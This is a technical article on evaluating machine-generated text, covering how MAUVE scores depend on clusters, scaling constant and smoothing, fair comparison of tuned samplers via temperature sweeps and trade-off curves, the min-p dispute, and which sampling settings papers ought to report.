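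The bound is more useful for showing how the error changes with the number of texts, *n*, and the number of clusters, *k*. Nearly all of the error comes from sampling, and halving the largest term takes four times as many texts. The bound is smallest when *k* is roughly the cube root of *n*, or about 17 clusters for 5,000 texts. In practice, so few clusters would give every system a score near 1. The default of 500 allows finer distinctions but increases the sampling error.

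The bound also helps explain a result from October 2026. Kornhardt and colleagues computed MAUVE for one diffusion language model while varying the number of texts and clusters. With one cluster for every ten texts, the score had still not settled at 5,000 texts. Under that rule, the bound's first two terms stay at 0.32 and 0.10 however many texts there are, so the bound never guarantees that the score will settle. Adding texts also adds clusters, which changes the quantity being estimated. Fixing the number of clusters and then adding texts avoids this, although the score still depends on the number chosen.

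### The scaling constant and the lowest possible score

A larger *c* lowers every imperfect score, including the minimum, which a system gets when its texts share no clusters with human texts.

With no shared clusters, the mixture *R* has λ times the human share in every cluster that contains human texts, so the ratio *P*/*R* is 1/λ and KL(*P*‖*R*) is −log λ. In the same way, KL(*Q*‖*R*) is −log(1 − λ). The points on the curve are therefore ((1 − λ)^*c*, λ^*c*), and for whole-number values of *c* the area under it is

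$$\int_0^1 \lambda^{c}\;c\,(1-\lambda)^{c-1}\,d\lambda=\frac{(c!)^2}{(2c)!}$$

This gives the 1/252 mentioned earlier for *c* = 5, but 1/6 for *c* = 2 and 1/2 for *c* = 1. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean a moderate match at *c* = 5 or no match at *c* = 1.

Pillutla and colleagues state that changing *c* never changes the ranking of systems, but this is guaranteed only when one system's curve lies entirely above the other's. Changing *c* raises both coordinates of every point to the same power, which keeps the higher curve on top. If the curves cross, the ranking can change, as an invented example shows. Suppose human texts are 80% news reports and 20% stories. A looping system writes 80% news and 20% loops, while a skewed system writes 27% news and 73% stories.

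| Scaling constant | Looping system | Skewed system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The looping system does better in the middle of the curve. The skewed system does better at the ends because it writes every kind of text that people write and no others. A large *c* shrinks the ends towards zero for both systems, so the middle decides the ranking. A small *c* gives the ends more weight, which can reverse the ranking. The two systems' scores are close at both *c* = 1 and *c* = 5, and it is hard to construct a much larger reversal, so the choice of *c* is unlikely to affect comparisons between clearly different systems.

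In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues also used other values of *c* for versions of MAUVE without clustering, such as 10 for a nearest-neighbour version and 2.5 for a classifier-based one. Scores from these versions are not comparable with standard MAUVE scores.

### Smoothing

Adding half a text to every cluster makes the two histograms more alike, which raises the score. The 2023 paper did this and the 2021 paper did not, so they report different scores for the same GPT-2 texts.

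| Texts | Without smoothing (2021) | With smoothing (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, top-p 0.95 | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| GPT-2 Large, ancestral sampling | 0.845 | 0.878 |
| GPT-2 Small, ancestral sampling | 0.589 | 0.655 |
| GPT-2 Medium, ancestral sampling | 0.373 | 0.446 |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding | 0.016 | 0.033 |

Smoothing did not change the ranking of the twelve GPT-2 settings. It raised the scores in these rows by between 0.015 and 0.073, so adding a fixed amount cannot convert unsmoothed scores to smoothed ones. Comparing a smoothed score with an unsmoothed one can also produce a false result. A new system that scored 0.950 with smoothing would appear to beat GPT-2 XL with top-p, which scored 0.940 without smoothing in 2021, but the same GPT-2 texts score 0.955 with smoothing.

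Smoothing has the most effect when many clusters contain no texts from one of the two sets. For greedy text, about 30% of the cluster counts were zero, compared with 2% to 8% for ancestral and top-p sampling. Smoothing also raises the minimum score. If 5,000 human texts are spread evenly over half of the 500 clusters and 5,000 machine texts over the other half, the smoothed score is about 0.012, three times the unsmoothed minimum. The scores for greedy news articles from Grover match this increase. They were almost at the minimum in both versions, at 0.005 in 2021 and 0.012 to 0.013 in 2023.

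In simulations, smoothing made estimates of the divergence more accurate when there were few texts per cluster, which is a good reason to use it. The only problem is that the smoothed and unsmoothed versions are both called MAUVE.

### Random seeds

K-means starts from randomly placed centres, so its clusters differ somewhat between runs. The sampler also produces different texts on each run. Neither source of randomness pushes the score in a particular direction. Across the eight GPT-2 settings with random sampling, the standard deviation over five runs was between 0.003 and 0.018 without smoothing. These figures do not separate the variation due to k-means from the variation due to the texts.

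Repeating a MAUVE measurement shows how much the score varies between runs, but not whether it is biased. If every run uses too few clusters, the scores can be close to one another and still all be too high. Pillutla and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation over several runs, and using more texts or more runs to compare systems with similar scores.

### Text length

Part of MAUVE's fall with text length may come from the prompts rather than from GPT-2 wandering off topic. Each machine text includes its human-written prompt, and the reference corpus contains the human text that follows the same prompt. A 35-token prompt makes up about 14% of a 256-token text but only 3% of a 1,024-token text. The larger human-written share in short texts probably raises their scores.

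Short texts also make it harder to tell systems apart, because the differences between them are often no larger than the variation between runs. Pillutla and colleagues therefore advise using texts of 512 tokens if possible. Human and machine texts should also have the same maximum length. Pimentel and colleagues showed in their damage tests that cutting one side short can lower the score even if the writing is equally good.

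### Reference corpus

A poorly matched reference corpus lowers every system's score, because the human and machine texts differ in genre or subject regardless of quality. For example, in their August 2026 study of the DRY penalty, Weidmann and colleagues used prompts that included dialogue, creative writing and structured formatting, but took their human reference texts from Wikipedia. All their reported scores were below 0.1. They note the mismatch and say that the scores can only rank the methods against each other.

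Even the ranking depends on the reference corpus. A penalty that makes dialogue slightly more like an encyclopaedia would score better against Wikipedia and worse against human dialogue.

In a second experiment, with models of 70 and 120 billion parameters, Weidmann and colleagues used each model's output without repetition control as the reference corpus. The score then measures how little a method changes the model's writing, so a method that did nothing would score near the top even if the original output was full of loops.

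### Checking three comparisons

In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues reported MAUVE scores for GPT-2 Large of 0.950 with locally typical sampling and 0.952 with top-p sampling. They rightly call the two samplers comparable. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.005 and 0.003, so the difference of 0.002 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.0026. If the true gap were 0.002, it would take about 34 runs of each sampler to make it twice its standard error.

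The second comes from Weidmann and colleagues' Wikipedia test, where text scored 0.095 with the DRY penalty and 0.077 without any penalty. These are averages over three models, with 293 machine texts and 293 human texts for each. In a simple case with two clusters, one mostly human and the other mostly machine, these scores would mean that the two histograms share about 22% and 19% of their probability, a difference of only six or seven texts out of 293.

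Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. A share of 20% in a sample of 293 has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The observed gap is about 2.2 points, and the standard error for the difference between two averages over three models is about 1.9. This rough calculation ignores the noise in the human sample. The sample was also well below the recommended 1,000 texts, and if the researchers' automatic cluster setting followed the usual rule, there were only about 29 clusters. The MAUVE result is therefore weak evidence that DRY makes text more human-like. The evidence that DRY reduces loops is much stronger because it comes from counting repeated sequences in more than 16,000 texts.

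The third is a hypothetical table in which several systems score between 0.010 and 0.014 with *c* = 5. Without smoothing, these scores mean that the human and machine histograms share roughly 4% to 6% of their probability. With smoothing and ten texts per cluster, systems that shared no clusters with human text would get these scores. In that case the ranking does not show which system is better, because MAUVE cannot distinguish bad text from much worse text once the clusters are separate. Lowering *c* would not help, since it would raise all the scores towards a higher floor.

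## How can two systems be compared fairly when each can be tuned?

Each score describes a system at one setting of its sampler, even when both scores come from the same procedure, with the same number of texts and the same clusters. The same model gets a different score at a different temperature. If two research groups each report one score, the better score may belong to the group that picked the better temperature for that metric.

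Tang and colleagues showed an extreme case of this with an invented language whose correct probabilities they knew. When they sampled with exactly those probabilities, the texts had a perplexity of 688.4 under GPT-2 Large. As they sharpened the probabilities, the variety of 3-grams fell sharply but perplexity also dropped, to 1.27, so ranking by perplexity alone would put the most distorted sampler first and the correct one last.

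### Rankings that change with temperature

Diffusion language models are trained to restore damaged copies of real texts, and they generate text by starting from noise or blanks and refining it over many steps. Pynadath and colleagues compared three small ones, MDLM, Duo and their own CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures. The table gives the unigram entropy of the texts they generated in 32 steps, with each model's temperature in brackets.

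| Combination | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.46 (0.925) | 5.58 (1.0) | 5.35 (0.875) |
| B | 5.73 (1.0) | 5.25 (0.9) | 5.55 (0.925) |
| C | 5.38 (0.9) | 5.56 (1.0) | 5.64 (0.95) |

The three combinations gave different perplexity rankings. CANDI has the lowest entropy in A, Duo in B and MDLM in C, and lower entropy reduces generation perplexity even if the text gets no closer to the scoring model. A researcher could therefore make any of the three models look best by choosing reasonable-looking temperatures.

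Pynadath and colleagues say the entropies are within about 0.3 of one another, which is true of combination A and nearly true of C. In B, however, the values after 8 steps run from 5.07 to 5.89, and both ends are outside the usual range for human web text. A and C are therefore better evidence than B that small differences in entropy can change a ranking.

### Comparing whole curves

Reporting entropy alongside perplexity helps, but one pair of scores per system is often not enough to tell which is better. Suppose two systems have these invented scores and we know their true entropy per token.

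| System | Generation perplexity | Its logarithm | Entropy per token | Divergence from scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Second | 16 | 2.77 | 2.20 | 0.57 |

The second system has the better perplexity but is further from the scoring model. The divergence is the logarithm of perplexity minus the entropy, and here we know both. With real systems nobody knows the true entropy, and unigram entropy can't replace it because it is on a different scale. So we can only say which system is closer if one has both lower perplexity and higher entropy, which rarely happens at arbitrary settings.

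We can fix this by running each system at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy. This gives each system a trade-off curve instead of a point, and we can compare the curves at equal entropy or equal perplexity. If two systems have equal perplexity, the one with higher entropy has the smaller divergence. If one system has lower perplexity at every entropy, it is closer to the scoring model throughout. The three conflicting rankings above come from reading the same three curves at different places.

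Comparing curves does not always show that one system is best. When Pynadath and colleagues matched the models at the average entropy of human web text, about 5.43, Duo had the best perplexity. When they matched them at a perplexity of about 17.5, the value for human text under an ordinary language model, CANDI had the highest entropy. The curves must cross, so which model is better depends on the part of the range that matters to the user.

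Pynadath and colleagues defend their use of unigram entropy by pointing out that it limits how high the true entropy can be. But this limit does not determine which of two systems has the higher true entropy. A system that always wrote the same good article could have a normal unigram entropy and a low perplexity, so its curve would look excellent even though its true entropy is zero.

The method also needs a temperature setting that changes the output. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a sweep on ELF, a diffusion model that works with vectors and turns them into tokens only at the end.

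Raising the temperature of that last stage from 0.4 to 1.5 changed the unigram entropy only from 6.891 to 6.895, because the model was almost certain of every token by then. A sweep of that temperature therefore gives a single point, which *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* compares with a curve for GPT-2 Small. The study also tried a simpler last stage, which produced text with a low perplexity. Raising its temperature to bring its entropy closer to that of the official version made its perplexity much worse.

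A sweep can also show that two systems are more alike than they appear from single scores. Pynadath and colleagues found that models had nearly the same curves after 50,000 training steps as after a million. They suggest that small models may have little to gain from further training, or that perplexity may be too coarse to detect the improvement.

The idea of comparing curves is older than diffusion language models. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia and colleagues examined text generators trained against a classifier. These generators had seemed to beat ordinary language models on quality scores, but the ordinary models scored higher once their temperature was lowered. When the researchers swept the temperature and compared quality and diversity together, the ordinary models did better over the whole range.

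Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues applied the same approach to samplers in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), with people judging quality. All the methods they tried did about equally well when diversity was the priority, but top-p sampling did best when quality mattered more.

### Why temperature gives the best curve

A sweep of temperature has a theoretical justification, which Sima, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling*, set out as an optimisation problem. At step *t* the model gives probabilities *p*ₜ, and the sampler draws from some other distribution *q*ₜ. The aim is to make the text as varied as possible while keeping it plausible to the model:

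$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_n}\ \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(q_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_w q_t(w)\log p_t(w)\le\gamma n$$

The left side of the constraint is the cross-entropy, which is the expected total surprise, under the model, of the tokens the sampler chooses. When the generating model scores its own text, dividing the cross-entropy by the number of tokens gives the logarithm of generation perplexity. The budget γ is the average surprise allowed per token.

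To solve the problem, attach a price λ to the budget and a multiplier μₜ to the requirement that each *q*ₜ adds up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to *q*ₜ(*w*) to zero gives

$$-\log q_t(w)-1+\lambda\log p_t(w)+\mu_t=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q_t(w)\propto p_t(w)^{\lambda}$$

This is temperature sampling with *T* = 1/λ. A single budget covers the whole text, so λ and *T* are the same at every step.

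The five-token example from the first section shows the gain. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 and temperature sampling at 0.7 have the same cross-entropy, but temperature sampling has higher entropy.

| Sampler | door | window | letter | drawer | sky | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

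Giving a rare token a tiny probability adds relatively a lot of entropy but only a little surprise, so cutting the token off completely is never the best choice under this objective.

That does not refute the case for truncation, which is that models give nonsense tokens too much probability. The objective relies on the model's probabilities, so if "sky" makes no sense in the sentence, the objective still allows it, with a heavy penalty. This may be why top-p could win when people judged quality in the 2020 study. Sima and colleagues themselves remove every token with a probability below 0.0001 before applying temperature.

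The proof also assumes that the sampled tokens do not affect the model's later probabilities, but in real generation they do. The best distribution over whole texts then raises the probability of each complete text to the power λ. Sampling from it one token at a time requires an extra factor that accounts for what could follow each token. Ordinary temperature sampling omits that factor, so it only approximates the best curve.

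### Samplers compared at the same cross-entropy

The right temperature depends on the whole text, which does not exist yet when sampling starts. Sima and colleagues therefore propose Entropic Online Sampling (EOS). At each step, EOS finds the temperature at which sampling from all the model's distributions so far would have used exactly γ per token, then draws the next token at that temperature.

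Part of the motivation is a theorem about how long a random source takes to repeat itself. If the source's statistics do not change over time, the wait before a block of *n* tokens recurs grows roughly as *e* to the power *nH*, where *H* is the entropy per token. For a block of 16 tokens, the wait is about 3,000 tokens at an entropy of 0.5 and nearly 9 million at an entropy of 1. A language model's statistics do change as it writes, so the theorem only suggests that higher entropy should reduce repetition.

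One experiment found more entropy with EOS than with a fixed temperature of 0.7, but the comparison was not matched. The fixed temperature used well under half the budget (0.35 of 0.9 per token in the later generation test), so it was bound to have less entropy.

The later test is fairer because it compared samplers at the same measured cross-entropy. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 200 questions four times each, and the researchers blocked the end token so that every answer ran to 1,024 tokens. At a cross-entropy of about 0.50 per token, 2.0% of 16-word blocks in the EOS texts repeated an earlier block with at most one word changed, compared with 3.4% for top-p 0.95. The table compares EOS, at a budget of 0.9, with a fixed temperature that gives the same cross-entropy.

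| Measure | Fixed temperature | EOS |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-rep-4 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Repeated 16-word blocks | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Near-duplicate sentences | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 4-gram overlap between answers to one question | 0.019 | 0.011 |

EOS repeated itself less even though its entropy was lower by 0.037 per token, so total entropy does not explain the result. EOS raises the temperature when the text so far has been too predictable, as it is in a loop, which a fixed temperature cannot do. The timing of the randomness probably matters as well as the amount.

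At matched cross-entropy, top-p and locally typical sampling were no less repetitive than sampling at a fixed temperature, and min-p at 0.05 was only slightly less repetitive. Much of the difference between samplers at their default settings may therefore come from their different cross-entropies.

Matching two systems on average can still leave individual texts far apart. The researchers used a quarter of the questions to choose a fixed temperature, 1.03, that met a cross-entropy budget of 0.9. On the rest, cross-entropy averaged 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.33 between questions. EOS averaged 1.01, further over the budget, but its standard deviation was only 0.07. A version of EOS with a target slightly below the budget averaged 0.89.

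These results come from one model and one set of questions, and they measure repetition, not whether readers liked the answers. Forcing every answer to run to 1,024 tokens also encourages repetition, as forcing stories to run to 16,000 tokens did.

### Can tuning raise a MAUVE score?

If MAUVE responded only to real improvements in text, researchers could skip the sweeps and compare one MAUVE score per system. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that MAUVE's balance of quality and diversity "cannot be 'hacked' by tuning sampling hyperparameters". The evidence partly supports this claim if it means that tuning cannot produce a high score by making text more predictable, but contradicts it if it means that scores hardly depend on the sampler.

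Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide support in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, where they generated 5,120 texts from each of several diffusion models, including their own RePlaid. FLM and ELF had good perplexities when they used many steps, but far lower MAUVE scores than the other models. Their texts also had lower entropy than those from a version of RePlaid with similar perplexity.

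Increasing only the number of steps also improved perplexity but lowered MAUVE in one version of RePlaid, which feeds its previous guess at the text into the next step. Its perplexity was about 21 at 1,024 steps, much better than most rivals, but its MAUVE score fell at 512 and 1,024 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in MAUVE to the repeated feedback, which makes the model increasingly confident and its texts less varied than human writing.

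However, MAUVE scores still depended on the settings. With few steps, a more elaborate method of calculating each step gave RePlaid clearly higher scores than the standard random method. From 64 steps upwards, the standard method scored higher. A researcher could therefore change which method ranked higher by choosing the number of steps.

In a 2021 test by Pillutla and colleagues, switching from ancestral sampling to top-p more than doubled GPT-2 Medium's MAUVE score. GPT-2 Small with top-p also scored higher than GPT-2 Large with ancestral sampling, although the large model scored higher when both were tuned equally. Tuning only the small model would therefore reverse their ranking.

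Most of that rise was legitimate, since readers also preferred the top-p texts. But MAUVE can also give the wrong setting a higher score. Liu and colleagues found that high-temperature continuations scored higher than fresh human text (see the section on missed faults).

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how hard it is to tune two systems equally. Their method trains a diffusion model with extra information about the random choices of an ordinary language model. On web text, it improved MDLM's MAUVE score from 0.217 to 0.282 and its perplexity from 38.34 to 34.33. All the models used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9. But the researchers noticed that a low threshold reduced the variety of their model's texts less than the baseline's, so the same threshold does not put both models at the same point on their curves.

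Their model also has a setting that the baseline lacks. It takes random noise as an input, and the researchers scaled that noise to 0.85 of its normal size because this improved perplexity a lot and reduced entropy a little. The whole perplexity gain is a drop of 0.11 in average surprise per token, so an equal drop in entropy could account for all of it. The MAUVE gain is harder to explain this way, but sweeping the baseline's temperature would show how much of it the baseline could match.

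Yang and colleagues swept the temperatures of MDLM and Duo and found that neither system, even at its best temperature, was better than RePlaid without the feedback. Because the older systems were tuned, this result is more convincing than a comparison at default settings.

### The min-p dispute

Min-p sampling is the best-known case of a public dispute over unequal tuning. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and reported that it improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures, and that human readers clearly preferred it. Their evidence included benchmarks, a language model's judgements and a human evaluation.

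*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes all of this. Its reanalysis of the human ratings found that the original study had omitted some of the data and misused statistical tests. Once these problems were corrected, min-p did not beat the other samplers on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a new human evaluation, but the critics concluded that it did not show an advantage for min-p either.

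The critics also reran the benchmark tests over a much wider range of settings. Once they accounted for the number of settings tried for each sampler, min-p no longer outperformed the others.

The best of many noisy results usually overstates a system's true performance, and the overstatement grows with the number of settings tried. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a sampler's true accuracy is about 65% at every setting. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 10 settings will on average be 2.3 points above the true value, and the best of 60 will be 3.5 points above it. A sampler tested with 10 temperatures and 6 thresholds would therefore appear to beat an equally good one tested with 10 temperatures alone by more than a point. The gap is smaller when all the settings answer the same questions, because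 their errors are then correlated.

To compare tuned samplers fairly, researchers can try the same number of settings for each and compare the best results, or choose settings on one set of prompts and measure the scores on another.

In the story grades reported by Roush and colleagues, min-p has a large advantage over top-p when both run at temperature 2, but none when each runs at the temperature where it scored best.

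Min-p may still be useful because it keeps working over a wider range of temperatures, which protects users who set the temperature too high. This is a different benefit from producing better text at the best setting. We would need trade-off curves with human judgements to tell whether min-p at a high temperature produces more varied stories than top-p at a moderate one, at equal quality. The disputed ratings are the closest evidence available, and on reanalysis they do not favour min-p.

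### More than two criteria

A curve can show two scores, but text has more than two qualities that matter. The usual solution is to take a weighted average of the scores, but the ranking then depends on the weights. In this invented example, readers grade three settings from 0 to 10.

| Setting | Quality | Variety | Equal weights | Quality counts double | Variety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
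| A | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

A is better than B under any weights because it is better on both criteria. Whether A is better than C depends on the weights. A partial ordering therefore ranks A above B and leaves A and C unranked.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, compare decoding methods using partial orderings based on criteria such as coherence, diversity and perplexity. For people who need a single number, they also propose Q\*Text, a summary score that combines the three criteria, but this brings back the problem of how to choose the weights.

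Unlike averages, partial orderings are also unaffected by duplicate criteria, because a setting that does better on one also does better on the other. The OPT coherence score and generation perplexity are nearly the same measurement, so averaging them counts predictability twice. Perplexity still has to be scored by its distance from the human value, even in a partial ordering.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* extends the idea to samples of prompts and to human ratings. Its method has four steps:

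1. Give each decoding method's continuation of each prompt a list of scores. For an automatic score, the size of a difference means something. For a human rating, only the order does.
2. Consider every way of turning such a list into one grade that never lowers the grade when all the scores rise, and that respects the size of differences where they mean something.
3. Say that one method dominates another if its average grade is at least as high under every one of these ways.
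4. Keep the methods that no other method strictly dominates. These form the front.

A statistical test then checks whether a method's place on the front would hold for new prompts. The method must pass a separate comparison with every competitor. The test also measures what share of the prompts could come from a different source before the conclusion fails. This robustness check matters for human ratings because someone who has just read an excellent text may judge the next one more harshly.

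The researchers tried this on human-written continuations and on continuations by Qwen 2.5 7B, which were generated with beam search, contrastive search, and temperature, top-k and top-p sampling. They compared them on Q\*Text and two sets of human ratings, and concluded that the human continuations were at least competitive with all five methods. This is a modest finding, because a place on the front means only that nothing else is better on every criterion.

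Without weights, a comparison leaves more methods unranked as criteria are added. Each extra criterion gives a method another chance to be best at something, so with enough criteria nearly every method ends up on the Pareto front.

Partial orderings also require tuning. If each method is compared at only one setting, a poorly chosen temperature can keep a good method off the Pareto front. Comparing several settings of each method as separate entries avoids this. With two criteria, the resulting front is the outer edge of the methods' trade-off curves.

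Few studies go this far. The same paper surveyed text-generation research from 2022 to 2024 and found that the share of papers reporting several scores side by side rose from 83.9% to 88.0%, while the share analysing them together fell from 10.2% to 7.6%. The share using any statistical test or confidence interval fell from 32.6% to 28.0%.

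## What should be reported about sampling settings?

Papers should report the temperature along with any truncation threshold, because the same threshold can give very different results at different temperatures. Roush and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a coding agent on 50 real software issues. With top-p 0.9, it resolved 46% of them at temperature 1 and none at temperature 1.5.

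### How far accuracy moves with the settings

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured these effects on competition mathematics in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine open reasoning models on three problem sets, changing one condition at a time. The smallest set, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems.

| What changed | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|
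| Random seed only | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p threshold, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

Most of the temperature effect is probably real, although the first two rows look alike. For the temperature sweep, the researchers averaged over several seeds, ten on the small problem sets. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of ten has a standard error of about 1.6, and the best and worst of the eleven temperatures would differ by about 5 points by chance alone.

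The evidence that the choice of evaluation software affects scores is weaker. One model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another, a difference of only four answers in 90 attempts. The other model tested scored 26.6% with both.

These figures come from problems with one right answer, so they do not carry over directly to stories or articles, but they show how easily an unreported setting can produce an apparent improvement. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% over their starting model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the three Open-RS models on AIME 2024 under identical conditions, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the starting model, with standard deviations of 4.6 to 7.7 points.

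Nobody seems to have counted how often papers leave out their sampling settings. The closest evidence is a table in the same study showing how 21 open reasoning models were evaluated. One entry has neither a temperature nor a top-p value. Two more lack a top-p value, but they used temperature 0, where top-p makes no difference. Four entries do not name the evaluation software.

Papers more often used different sampling settings than left them unreported. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and attempts per problem from 1 to 64.

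### The settings to list

A reader needs these details to repeat an experiment with generated text:

- The exact model and version, with the date of access if it runs on an online service. On 8 October 2026, Google (2026) announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An experiment that ran past that date with unchanged code covers two models.
- The temperature, even if it is the default. Moonshot AI lists defaults of 0.0, 0.6 and 1.0 for three of its own model families.
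- Every threshold and penalty, with a note that all others were off. In the Llama 3.2 experiment described earlier, a repetition penalty of only 1.05 went with a perplexity of 108, against 14 for human text.
- The order in which the settings apply, because programs have different defaults and the order changes the candidate set.
- The inference engine, its version and the hardware, along with any custom sampling code. The name of the engine does not settle the order by itself. Roush and colleagues used vLLM but replaced its built-in sampling with their own code.
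- The full prompt, including any chat template, and the limit on output length. In the mathematics tests, instruction-tuned models did worse without their template, and short limits cut off answers before the models had finished.
- The stopping rule. Forcing a model to keep writing makes loops much more common than letting it stop.
- The seeds and the number of texts per prompt. With one text per prompt, no score can reveal that a system always gives the same answer. A seed does not guarantee an exact repeat either. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort", so the spread over several runs is more useful than the seed alone.

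### What to add for MAUVE

Papers that give a MAUVE score should also report the number of texts on each side, the number of clusters, the scaling constant, the smoothing, the embedding model, the reference corpus and the spread over seeds. This matters in recent work on private synthetic text, where researchers generate text to stand in for confidential documents, with a mathematical limit on how much it can reveal about any one person. Many use MAUVE to compare the synthetic text with the real documents, but they compute it in different ways.

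*InvisibleInk* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 texts per side and one cluster for every 20 texts, so its smallest comparisons have five clusters. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses 40,000 synthetic texts and at most 500 clusters. The two papers also use different embedding models, so their scores can't be compared.

Settings can also differ within one paper. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) follows the usual rule of one cluster per ten texts, which gives 500 clusters for most methods but 200 for a competing method with fewer texts. It notes that fewer clusters produce a higher score, so the comparison favours the competitor. Using the same number of texts and clusters for every method would remove this advantage.

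The scaling constant can mislead readers more than any other setting. *EPSVec* (2026) notes that earlier work used 0.9 instead of the usual 5, and that its own method would get a near-perfect score with that value. The formula for the lowest possible score shows why. At 0.9, a system whose texts share no clusters with human writing still scores 0.55. The system from the earlier two-cluster example, which wrote 80% news where people wrote 50%, would score 0.99 instead of 0.88.

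*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) is a good example of what to report. It gives the embedding model, the number of texts per side (1,000), the number of clusters (100), the scaling constant (5), the share of variance kept when compressing the vectors (90%) and the number of k-means restarts. *ContinuousBench* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The survey *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the sample sizes, the number of clusters and any compression of the vectors, and repeating the calculation on random samples to get a standard error.

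Papers should also report the embedding model's length limit. *ACTG-ARL* uses embedding models that process up to 512 tokens, which matches the length of its texts. If the texts were longer, tokens past the limit would usually not affect the score.

### Choosing a setting without flattering it

As in the min-p dispute, the best of several noisy results overstates a system's true performance. MAUVE has this problem too when researchers choose a setting by its score and then report that same score. Suppose four top-p thresholds are equally good, each with a true MAUVE of 0.940, and chance moves each measurement by about 0.010. An invented set of results might look like this:

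| Top-p threshold | MAUVE on the prompts used for choosing | MAUVE on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.934 | 0.946 |
| 0.92 | 0.951 | 0.938 |
| 0.95 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.944 |

Choosing a threshold of 0.92 and reporting its score of 0.951 would overstate the sampler's performance by 0.011 because of chance. On average, the best of four such measurements is 0.010 too high, and the best of twenty is 0.019 too high. Ancestral sampling has no threshold to tune, so its score doesn't have this bias.

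In their 2021 GPT-2 comparison, Pillutla and colleagues reported the best of four thresholds. The gain from choosing the best threshold was too small to explain top-p's lead over ancestral sampling. But even a gain of 0.003 would exceed the 0.002 gap between top-p and locally typical sampling in their later results.

Testing on new prompts shows whether a setting scored well by chance, but it does not correct faults in the score itself. High-temperature text can get a higher MAUVE score than human text, so a search guided by MAUVE could settle on a temperature that is too high, and the score on new prompts would be just as misleading. A paper should therefore name the score it used to choose its settings and also report a score or human judgement that was not used in the choice.

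A fair procedure splits the prompts and their matching human texts into two parts before generating anything. The researchers test the same number of settings for each system on the first part and pick one setting per system by the named score. They then run only those settings on the second part and report the results. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* does something similar for a text classifier. It sets aside a tenth of the synthetic data to choose the best version of the classifier, then measures accuracy on real data not used for that choice.

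Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. The tuning should use different problems from the final test.

Roush and colleagues checked their coding results on 100 new issues. At temperature 2, top-nσ had resolved 51%, 72% and 58% of the original issues with three Qwen models, and it resolved 46%, 62% and 53% of the new ones. The drop may be chance, but reporting only the original figures would have made top-nσ look slightly better than it did on all the evidence. Top-p resolved none in either set, so the main finding held.

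Publishing the whole sweep lets readers see whether the chosen setting is one of many good ones or an isolated peak. It also lets them draw the trade-off curves described in the previous section. If part of a sweep is missing, the paper should explain why. Roush and colleagues state that one of their analyses covers 19 of 22 settings because of a labelling error in their script.

### When the service fixes the settings

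Many leading commercial models no longer let users choose the sampling settings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only temperature 1. The forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows the error message a user got after requesting 0.1. But GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none", according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. OpenAI warns in *Create chat completion* that parameter support can differ between models.

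Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google ignores these settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and plans to return an error for them in future generations of models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that custom frequency and presence penalties already cause an error.

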